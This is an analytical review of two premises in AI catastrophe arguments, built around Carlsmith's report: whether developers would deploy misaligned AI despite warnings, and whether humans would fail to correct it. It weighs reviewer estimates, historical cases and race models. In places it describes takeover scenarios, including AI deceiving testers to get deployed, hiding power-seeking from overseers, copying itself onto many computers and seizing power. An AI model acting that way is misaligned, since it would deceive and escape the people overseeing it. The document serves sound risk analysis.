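# Would misaligned AI be deployed despite warnings and go uncorrected? The evidence for two premises in AI catastrophe arguments

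## The deployment and correction steps in arguments for AI catastrophe

Arguments that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe usually start with claims about the technology. In these arguments, developers learn to build systems that plan and act on their own. Some of those systems acquire objectives that nobody intended, and they seek money, computers or influence, which help with almost any objective. A system that stays in its laboratory is much less likely to hurt anyone, so a catastrophe normally also requires that somebody put the system to use and that everybody else fail to stop it once it does damage. Those two steps are claims about companies, governments and the people who run them.

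A *misaligned system* is an AI system that would, in some situations that arise in use, seek power in ways its makers did not intend. The *deployment premise* is that some actors would put a misaligned system to real use, knowingly or not, despite warning signs. The *correction premise* is that, once such systems cause harm, humans would fail to stop them before losing control for good.

Both premises appear in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith laid out an argument with six premises and assigned a probability to each. He posted a preprint of the report in June 2022 and later cut it to less than half its length for an Oxford University Press volume. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) treats his argument as a leading formulation before disputing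 two of its premises.

### Carlsmith's six premises and his numbers

The argument concerns the period up to 2070. The labels in the table are shorthand, but the probabilities are Carlsmith's. The last column shows their running product.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
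| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
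| 6. Catastrophe: that loss destroys most of the value of humanity's long-term future | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps are true. Multiplying the figures together therefore gives the probability that every step is true, which is about 5% in Carlsmith's estimate.

The 40% for disempowerment assumes a world in which powerful systems exist, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. It is not Carlsmith's overall probability that AI takes power from humanity by 2070, so someone who finds the whole story far-fetched could consistently give that line of the table a high number. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises as true and let that change their other beliefs, so they treat the steps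 as less connected than they are. He also worries that each added premise lowers the total simply because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. As a partial check, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got roughly 5%.

He presents the figure as uncertain. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals of about 0.1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. When he posted the draft report for comment, he called his views "rough, unstable" and personal. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the individual premises. Riley Harris's 2023 *Summary* of the argument describes it as possibly "a rough quantitative model", which seems about right. The numbers are much more useful for finding where people disagree than for forecasting.

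### Where the people come in

The claim that somebody will deploy a misaligned system appears only implicitly, in two of the six premises. The difficulty premise compares two engineering tasks, but the unsafe systems in it must be "at least superficially attractive to deploy", which depends on who is considering them and what they stand to gain. The damage premise is about *deployed* systems, so anyone who accepts it has accepted that deployment happened.

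Carlsmith's comments on his 40% estimate for the difficulty premise show that it depends heavily on how people would judge the risks. He expects regulation, liability, public backlash and the threat of personal harm to make decision-makers wary of systems whose safety remains in real doubt. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems early, unless the systems deceive their testers. But some decision-makers may misjudge how well they can control a profitable system, and others may know the risk and deploy it anyway.

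Correction also matters to more than one premise. Carlsmith leaves a 35% chance that the damage premise is false, partly because he expects a good number of *warning shots* first, which are early, containable failures that show a more serious one is possible. For the trillion dollars of damage to occur, people must have responded inadequately to those failures. His other reasons are that the systems might have limited abilities or short planning horizons, and that firms and governments have strong motives to avoid mistakes on this scale. The disempowerment premise also depends on whether people correct the problem, but at a later and worse stage. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, by Carlsmith's reckoning, and well under the $16 trillion that one estimate gives for Covid-19 in the United States. The world has absorbed losses of that size. Carlsmith thinks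 it might still correct the problem at that point, though things would look dire.

So his table contains no number for the deployment premise and none for the correction premise, but it does allow a rough estimate of how much the total probability depends on them. The damage and disempowerment premises together have a probability of 26%. If both were certain and the other premises stayed the same, the total would rise from about 5% to about 20%. If instead the disempowerment premise alone were cut from 40% to 4%, as a confident believer in human institutions might do, the total would fall to about 0.5%. Two people who agree entirely about the technology could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of forty because they disagree about what people will do about it. Other forecasters have given these premises quite different probabilities.

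### Why anyone would deploy a misaligned system

Carlsmith begins with the case against his own conclusion. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep crashing. Similarly, people would not buy a house-cleaning robot that kills the cat. Accidents also cost manufacturers money. He cites about $20 billion in direct costs to Boeing from the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. A severe enough failure would also harm the people who approved the deployment.

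He concedes part of this. Systems that misbehave openly are not useful, and he does not expect anyone to deploy them on purpose. He is concerned about systems that do well in testing and look valuable, but would still seek power in some situation the tests did not cover. The decision to deploy such a system depends on what decision-makers believe about it and which drawbacks and benefits they count, and he gives several reasons why they might get both wrong.

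**Externalities.** A company that deploys a risky system collects the profit, while most of the possible harm falls on other people, including people not yet born. Carlsmith compares this with carbon emissions, whose social cost emitters largely do not pay. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because an emitter suffers little and late from its own emissions, whereas a developer could be among the first people harmed by its own AI. But he argues that any single deployment may add only a little risk, so self-preservation only weakly discourages each one, even though the risks add up across many deployments. He adds that people have often risked their lives for power, glory or a cause.

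Competition may lead AI developers to skip some safety work, because that work takes time. If one developer skips some for fear that a rival will gain from being first, the rival has reason to skip some too. But Carlsmith does not treat this as a law. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, and this has not led to a general collapse of drug safety, possibly because regulation, liability and customers have set a floor. Whether AI resembles pharmaceuticals or carbon emissions is an empirical question, as Carlsmith says of such dynamics generally. Fear of a race also doesn't settle what a worried person should do about it. Carlsmith himself joined the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he wrote that the company does real harm by worsening race dynamics, but that the good it does probably outweighs this harm.

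**The number of actors** affects the risk of deployment. Once one developer can build such systems, others will follow, with different beliefs and tolerances for risk, and it may take only one of them to deploy. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of deploying a misaligned system, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that probability is 23% for five developers and 64% for twenty. This calculation, which is not Carlsmith's, assumes independence. But developers share techniques, hire from one another and answer to the same regulators, and Carlsmith notes that the safety of their systems may be correlated for such reasons. Extra developers would add little risk if one method made every system safe, or if every system shared a hidden flaw that made one developer nearly as dangerous as twenty.

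Carlsmith illustrates the role of usefulness with a thought experiment. Scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and plan winning military campaigns in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees have no real wish to help, and in some circumstances they would take power. Then a pandemic breaks out. Carlsmith thinks that somebody would use the chimpanzees, that somebody else would then use them to win an election or a market, and that people who abstained would lose to people who did not. The example is persuasive that people would be tempted to use the chimpanzees, but less persuasive about how many safeguards they would keep in place, which is much of what the dispute is about.

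An AI system with long-term objectives may achieve them better if it is deployed, since deployment brings influence. Such a system has a reason to behave well in tests regardless of what it would do later, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed. Carlsmith calls this kind of deception a fairly specific behaviour that requires a particular pattern of incentives, and says he is unsure how common it would be.

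These reasons support different versions of the deployment premise. Externalities and competition would lead people to deploy a system they have cause to distrust, while deception would lead them to deploy one they trust. If the deception works perfectly, there may be no warning sign to disregard. Past cases of firms overriding their own engineers are relevant to the first version but provide almost no evidence about the second.

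### Why correction might fail

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power it was not meant to have and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Sometimes this would be trivial, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and switches it off. It would be harder if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

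One optimistic argument is based on warning shots. Weak systems should misbehave clumsily and get caught, so if progress is gradual, the world will see plenty of small failures before any large one and will stop building systems that keep failing in frightening ways. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel making roughly this case in 2020. Carlsmith also expects warning shots, but thinks it overoptimistic to rely on the world to stop building such systems.

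Recognising a problem does not solve it. A warning may bring money and attention to a technical problem that remains hard, or developers may fix it only superficially. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it not to lie, or it may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect, and the two results look the same from outside.

Warnings might also become rarer as systems improve. A more capable system can better predict which attempts at gaining power its overseers would catch, so it makes fewer visible attempts, whether or not its objectives have changed. Developers might conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that the early failures came from incompetence rather than bad objectives. In most industries, a falling accident rate is at least some evidence of rising safety, because a faulty part such as a brake does not learn to pass inspections. Carlsmith's point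 is that fewer visible failures might not be evidence of safety in strategic systems.

His remaining reason is that some actors will go ahead anyway. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept it for profit or advantage. He finds it plausible that at some stage nearly all careful developers will know that existing systems are prone to seek power in realistic circumstances, and that people will still use those systems. He again compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at high levels in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and emissions were still an unsolved problem when he wrote. He concedes "many disanalogies", including that harm from an AI system could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

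Carlsmith also thinks serious incidents would probably lead to wider responses such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements and changes in engineering practice. A sufficiently frightening failure, he thinks, could produce measures that seem impossible beforehand, up to a global ban on some kinds of system. Societies have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States and elsewhere, perhaps to the world's net loss. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. People have refrained from cloning humans and from some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly on ethical grounds, and his impression is that armies used chemical weapons in combat less in the Second World War than in the First. He writes that responses like these "could well be enough to avert catastrophe".

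In his account, the main things that could defeat them are the speed of AI progress and the competitive disadvantage of safe systems. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, abilities may rise faster than laws and safety practice can follow. If safe systems cost more or perform worse than risky ones (sometimes called an alignment tax), careful actors fall behind, including those using safe AI to contain unsafe AI. Misaligned systems might also behave well for a long time after deployment and act on their goals only once some other disruption has made success more likely. In that case, the correction would have to come before most people had seen any harm.

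### What sort of support these claims have

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, distinguish three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic. An *inductive* estimate is based on how often similar things happened before. A car insurer, for example, estimates one driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form the *reference class*, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a frequency. A *deductive* estimate is based on a trusted theory or model. In their fictional example, Sherlock Holmes gives exactly two-thirds as the chance of catching a burglar because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel and how far he has got. Estimates of asteroid risk combine the two, since astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics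 to extrapolate to large ones. A *subjective* estimate reports a person's judgment, with no stated frequency or model behind it.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that published probabilities of human extinction from AI are all subjective, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has a theory of it. They allow that the fit of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", but they put AI extinction at the far end of the scale, where the fit is poorest. They argue about the outcome as a whole, and in particular about losing control of superintelligent machines. The deployment and correction premises are narrower. Organisations have long launched risky products and ignored or heeded warnings, so there are candidate reference classes to examine, though whether any of them fits misaligned AI is a harder question.

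Carlsmith says that his estimates are subjective. His reasoning about competition is deductive in form, but he doesn't claim to have a trustworthy model, and he warns that political reality differs from game theory. He uses climate change to illustrate warnings failing, and the 737 MAX, the drug industry, nuclear power, nuclear weapons, cloning, genetic engineering and chemical weapons to illustrate restraint or the consequences of lacking it. He doesn't count how many dangerous technologies societies have considered, what share they gave up, or how long that took. These eight cases, chosen to make points in both directions, can show that each outcome is possible but not which is more common.

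The main review of evidence for the wider argument, Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), does not fill this gap. Hadshar drew on published work, interviews with six AI researchers and a new database of examples, and concentrated on whether AI systems will develop misaligned goals and seek power. She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose. For power-seeking, she found strong conceptual arguments but, as of 2023, no public example in a real system. Her list of claims includes permanent human disempowerment, but she did not review that claim. An appendix matches Carlsmith's premises to her claims and shows no counterpart for his premise about incentives to build and deploy. Her judgment that the evidence is "concerning but inconclusive" therefore applies only to the technical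 half of the argument, not to the half about human decisions.

Critics have mostly focused on other steps too. In the objections Thorstad surveys, critics question whether such powerful systems are feasible by 2070, what "disempowerment" would amount to, and whether a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad himself disputes the claim that AI agents will seek power to a catastrophic degree. He also discusses a premise that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, but he disputes how badly misaligned those agents would be and spends little time on whether people would release them.

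An argument for AI catastrophe needs separate evidence for each stage, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) emphasizes. The paper includes competitive deployment among the possible causes and failed intervention among the later steps, but it gives no probabilities.

Inductive evidence for the deployment premise would be a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome within a reference class. Here it would be how often organisations went ahead with a launch when people inside them had credible warnings. The count should include launches that were delayed or cancelled, but these are hard to find because people seldom investigate disasters that did not happen. Studies that begin from famous accidents suffer from *selection on the outcome*, which means that they choose cases because they ended badly and so make bad outcomes look more common than they are. Deductive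 evidence would be a model of competing developers whose predictions hold up when researchers test them on real people. AI companies' responses when their own tests raised concerns are more direct evidence than either, although the systems involved so far have been weaker than the ones Carlsmith describes.

The correction premise is harder to support from history because it concerns permanent failure. Products such as asbestos and leaded petrol can stay on sale for decades after the first warnings and still be withdrawn eventually. A record of such delays supports the premise only alongside an estimate of how long humans would have before a misaligned system put itself beyond their control. The history of products can show how long correction takes, but it can't supply that estimate, which depends on how fast AI abilities grow and how well systems can hide what they are doing.

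## What reviewers and forecasters said about the two steps

Carlsmith's employer gathered outside opinions on his draft in two rounds. In the first, which began in 2021, it invited twelve reviewers to read the report, comment on each stage and give each premise a conditional probability. Four were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda came from AI safety research or forecasting. One anonymous reviewer was a software engineer on an AI research team, and another was an academic computer scientist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), described himself as less familiar with the debate. Ben Garfinkel, who answered the same questions, had already commented on earlier drafts. Instead of answering the questions, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote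 free-form *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). The twelve were not a random sample, so their answers illustrate views an informed reader could hold without showing how common those views are.

None of them gave a probability for the deployment premise. The questionnaire's part on deployment included a question about whether Carlsmith's discussion was persuasive, but its probability question was about the difficulty premise, which compares how hard safe and unsafe systems are to build. The next question, on damage, was about systems already in use. The closest figures are therefore those for the damage and disempowerment premises.

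The second round used *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 of them under a $231,000 contract with Open Philanthropy. They first answered nearly the same questions individually. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge each other and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added forecasts. It reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports medians of 25% for the damage premise and 5% for the disempowerment premise, compared with his own estimates of 65% and 40%.

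### How much the two premises change the total

The last column of the table below keeps Carlsmith's figures for the other four premises (feasibility, incentives, difficulty and catastrophe) and changes only these two.

| Source of the estimates | Damage | Disempowerment, given damage | Both | Total, with Carlsmith's other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | over 80% | well under 1% | under 1% | under 0.2% |
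| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5.1% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 7.9% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 14% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 14% |
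| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 17% |
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% | 18% |

With the probabilities of the other premises held fixed, Thorstad's numbers give a total probability of 0.03% and Kokotajlo's give 17%, nearly 600 times as high. Soares's numbers, which he chose off the cuff, give a slightly higher total than Kokotajlo's.

The exercise is a bit artificial, because the reviewers imagined different worlds when they took the earlier premises as true. Thorstad gave the difficulty premise 0.1%, so his other two answers concern a situation he considers almost impossible. A reviewer could also give a low overall estimate without having much faith in human institutions. Wallace put the whole argument at about 2%, mainly because he gave powerful planning systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. If they arrived and safe ones were much harder to build, he thought a disaster nearly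 certain and permanent loss of control likely.

The combined column is safer to compare than the middle columns. Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner, for example, gave similar combined figures but very different ones in the middle columns. Anonymous 1 expected warning shots and feedback to stop nearly all failures before they cost a trillion dollars, but expected the rare exceptions to be uncontrollable. Aschenbrenner thought a trillion dollars of damage quite plausible, since a committed terrorist group could already do a great deal of damage without AI, but expected people to regain control afterwards. Garfinkel found the two premises hard to judge separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows growth, and each would require a different sort of misalignment. He would have preferred to estimate permanent disempowerment directly.

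The superforecasters were more sceptical of the overall argument than Carlsmith, mostly because of what they expected to happen after the technology existed. They gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, against his 65%, 80% and 40%, so they thought the dangerous technical situation was about twice as likely as he did (42% against 21%). But their probability for damage followed by disempowerment was only about a twentieth of his. They also gave just 40%, against his 95%, to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but that difference explains much less of the gap.

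### Reasons drawn from past cases

Soares and Aschenbrenner both appealed to Covid-19 and drew opposite conclusions. Soares called the pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot about biological risk and predicted that the world would waste it. He expected no worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more dangerous so that scientists can study them. He thought this research had dubious benefits and only a handful of academics defending it. He argued that if governments can't stop it, they will hardly restrain AI, which has huge companies behind it and visible economic benefits. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling".

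Aschenbrenner thought the pandemic showed that societies are far too cautious about new technology. The United States suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. He thought such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given the first country to run them a large advantage. No country let companies sell vaccines before regulators had approved them, either. He argued that governments stayed cautious despite the kind of competitive pressure that is supposed to make AI developers reckless.

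The two accounts are compatible. A vaccine maker needs permission to sell a vaccine, so the vaccine is delayed if nobody acts, whereas a gain-of-function experiment usually goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. The pandemic may therefore be better evidence of how much the default rule matters than of how cautious people are in general. Restraint also doesn't require wisdom. Carlsmith pointed out in his replies to Soares that some things one might call incompetence could help with AI, such as instinctive suspicion of strange technology or an outsized reaction to a small accident. He cited Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as warning shots that did far less harm than Covid-19 and still changed policy.

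Anonymous 1 objected to Carlsmith's comparison with climate change. Almost every firm and household can emit carbon, but far fewer organisations will be able to build the AI systems in question. That should make agreement and monitoring easier, at least at first. The objection weakens as more organisations become able to build such systems, and it applies less to the risk that one reckless developer could cause a disaster on its own.

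On whether misaligned AI would be corrected, Aschenbrenner also cited Amazon and the Chinese state. He considers both powerful and imperfectly aligned with humanity's interests (in China's case, badly misaligned), and thinks that rivals and institutions generally keep such agents in check. Carlsmith replied that humans have competed with and restrained one another throughout history, yet chimpanzees have still lost nearly all their power to humans. The Amazon and China examples show that people can contain other people's organisations, but not what happens when the powerful parties are much more capable than any human.

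### Reasons drawn from how AI systems would interact

Aschenbrenner thought misaligned AI would be easy to correct mainly because he pictured a world with many AI systems. People could use some of these, including narrow systems built for tasks such as cyber-defence, against a misaligned one. The misaligned system would also need computing hardware, which governments could seize. They could also stop chip shipments with a navy or destroy data centres with missiles. He thought a system would need one of two advantages to overcome these defences. The first is "foom", a jump in ability so fast that one system outstrips everything else before anyone can respond. The second is deception that many systems keep up together for years, appearing harmless in every test while rival armies hand them control.

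Carlsmith disputed the claim that disempowerment requires either. He asked Aschenbrenner to imagine several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check indefinitely while humans lost the ability to compete with any of them. The systems' failures could also be correlated without coordination, because if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Using one misaligned system to fight another requires controlling the first, which is close to the original problem. It also gives the first system's owner a reason to make it stronger.

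Carlsmith also questioned how much control over hardware would achieve. Training takes most of the computing power, so a system that already exists might be dangerous with a small share of the world's chips. It could buy or steal more, or persuade people to provide them, and governments might not agree that there was anything to stop. He expected many smaller power grabs to go uncorrected. For example, the world might tolerate a system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money, as it tolerates other problems.

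These replies weaken the argument that competition among AI systems is enough to protect humans, but they don't show that humans would fall behind. Whether humans would depends on how much advantage misaligned planning systems have over people with safer tools, and neither man had a measurement of it. Aschenbrenner's 20% and Carlsmith's 40% mostly reflect different guesses about that advantage.

Soares expected few warning shots of any size. He thought an AI system's power would rise abruptly as the quality of its thinking improved, much as a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't replace fewer hours by trained engineers. Developers might then take only a weekend to pass through the narrow range of ability in which a system could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered revising his figure for the disempowerment premise to reflect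 a closer link with the damage premise.

Carlsmith also described a disaster that he thought would change policy. In it, a rogue AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and humans regain control only by turning off the entire internet. He expected this to lead to research bans and threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this particular event might break the momentum behind AI, but he doubted that any event would be harmful without being fatal to humanity. Their dispute here is largely about whether such a disaster is likely to happen, so proof that governments respond well to great disasters would not change Soares's estimate much.

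### Predictions about how people would behave

Soares expected developers to deploy systems that did not even look very safe, and he argued from hypothetical scenarios rather than past cases or a model. In one, an AI system drafts plans to kill all humans, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although critics warn that this hides the behaviour without removing it. In another, staff who see the danger have too little standing in the company to be heard. In a third, a government is already rashly using a copy of an unsafe system, so the original developers decide that their own deployment is the lesser risk. Carlsmith found the third scenario easy to imagine. He thought the head of an AI company who saw actual plans for human extinction would react much more strongly than Soares supposed, though he was less sure about subtler signs.

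These are competing forecasts of how managers would act under pressure, so they are subjective estimates as defined earlier. Carlsmith proposed turning them into specific predictions, perhaps starting with the case of a system visibly trying to kill people.

Kokotajlo's figures of 90% and 95% also reflect a low opinion of how civilisation would respond. He noted that much optimism depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways suitable ones might not occur. Nanda complained that Carlsmith's treatment of deployment concentrated on rational actors who weigh costs and benefits, and neglected bias. If biased judgment is the main danger, studies of how managers read ambiguous warnings are more relevant than models of rational competitors, and paying developers to be careful will help less than Carlsmith's discussion of externalities suggests. Nanda also wanted a separate premise for warning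 shots, which would have shown how much each answer depended on them.

Lifland thought the list of premises leads readers to ask whether one particular system would take over. He preferred to ask how the world could reach a state in which no actor deploys a system capable of taking over. In his view, such a state is much harder to achieve than keeping one system from taking over, and this supports high probabilities that otherwise feel overconfident.

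Garfinkel, a sceptic, wrote that Carlsmith's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other section, and that the thought experiment about engineered chimpanzees helped. He found the discussion of correction "reasonably persuasive", but wanted to know whether disempowerment would come piece by piece or through one decisive event, because that affects how feasible correction is. Carlsmith replied that he was more hopeful about slow, piecemeal losses, because people could notice them and organise against them. He put most weight on scenarios in which some systems decisively seized power, or in which misaligned systems all over the world gained power over a period of perhaps less than five years.

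### The multiple-stage objection

Some reviewers emphasized Carlsmith's own worry that a long list of premises pushes the estimates down. Soares argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability near 50%. An argument with *n* steps then comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever its subject. He added that later conditional probabilities should often be extreme, because whatever made the first few steps of an unlikely story come true is probably still at work.

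This error is easy to make with the damage and disempowerment premises, because both depend on how competently people respond. Suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity is equally likely to respond carefully or carelessly. If it responds carefully, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 35%, and the chance of disempowerment after that damage is 10%. If it responds carelessly, the chances are 95% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's estimates, and they multiply to 26%. But if the damage occurs, the probability that humanity is responding carelessly rises from 50% to 73%. The chance of disempowerment given the damage is therefore 54%, and the probability of both is 35%. Carlsmith's 5% total would become about 7%. In this example, the error is much too small to explain the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates.

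Carlsmith accepted that people can make the mistake but denied that splitting an argument into steps always causes it. Some stories require several separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery just before being struck by lightning. When several premises share a cause, he preferred to make that cause a separate premise. Soares wanted a similar breakdown of the case for survival. For illustration, he supposed that humanity needs 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so the result depends on whether they are all necessary.

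Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of the whole argument. They gave 1%, while the product of their medians for the individual premises is about 0.2%. The gap is in the direction Soares would predict, but part of it may arise because multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the products. Among the twelve reviewers, for example, the medians for damage and disempowerment multiply to about 41%, but the median of their combined figures is about 30%.

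### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little after seeing the superforecasters' results. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people rate AI risk lower than he does. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to their forecasts alone, especially on long-range questions where they have less of a track record. He saw even less reason to defer on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since he considers that largely a question of ethics.

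He also pointed out a weakness in this position. Good forecasters may be better mainly at weighing considerations everyone already knows, and that skill might not show in what they write. He accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him somewhat less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a more organised attempt to resolve this kind of disagreement. Forecasters worried about AI debated sceptical forecasters, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. Their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. The researchers expected that resolving one of the most important short-term questions they had identified would narrow that gap by about one point.

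### A 2026 survey on competitive pressure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey that covered the pressure to release unsafe systems, although not in Carlsmith's terms. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings with reasons, see one another's answers and may then revise their own. From a list of 24 risks, the experts rated the severity of those within their own expertise by assigning probabilities to five levels of harm.

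One item was "competitive dynamics", meaning races between developers or states that make them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Assuming no new safeguards specific to AI, the experts gave this a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Its average severity of 3.49 out of 5 tied for the highest on the list. The bar for catastrophe was lower than Carlsmith's. It could be met by more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion (a tenth of his threshold for damage) or comparable harm to something like democracy.

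The experts also considered a scenario in which companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Their estimate for competitive dynamics was about ten percentage points lower in this scenario, at 7%. Their estimate for "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, fell by about the same amount, to 12%. The experts apparently thought that such efforts could remove more than half of the danger from competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because risks that start high have more room to fall and each expert may have pictured different measures. They also describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

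The study suggests that many specialists take seriously the possibility that developers would release systems under pressure. Its 16.6% figure combines the race, the release and the resulting harm, so it isn't the probability that a developer would deploy a misaligned system. The lower figure is conditional on companies and governments acting, but part of the correction premise is that they would not. Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers would do enough voluntarily, citing externalities and competition, much as Carlsmith does.

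## Models of technology races and experiments that test them

The experts who rated competitive dynamics highly in the 2025 survey were reporting their own judgment. Race models support the same worry by deduction. The modeller specifies what each developer can do, what it stands to gain or lose, and how much it knows, then works out what a self-interested developer would choose. The result is only as reliable as those assumptions, but anyone can inspect them.

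### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

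A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

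Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is shortest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the winner's system works with probability *s* whoever builds it, and the team gains an extra *e* if the working system is its own. Its expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. Its expected loss is ε/*n*, because it adds a probability ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

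If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e* (up to the maximum of 1) without making it worthwhile for the second team to cut corners and overtake it.

The table below applies the model's formulas to a few cases with µ = 1. Each entry is the probability of disaster.

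| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

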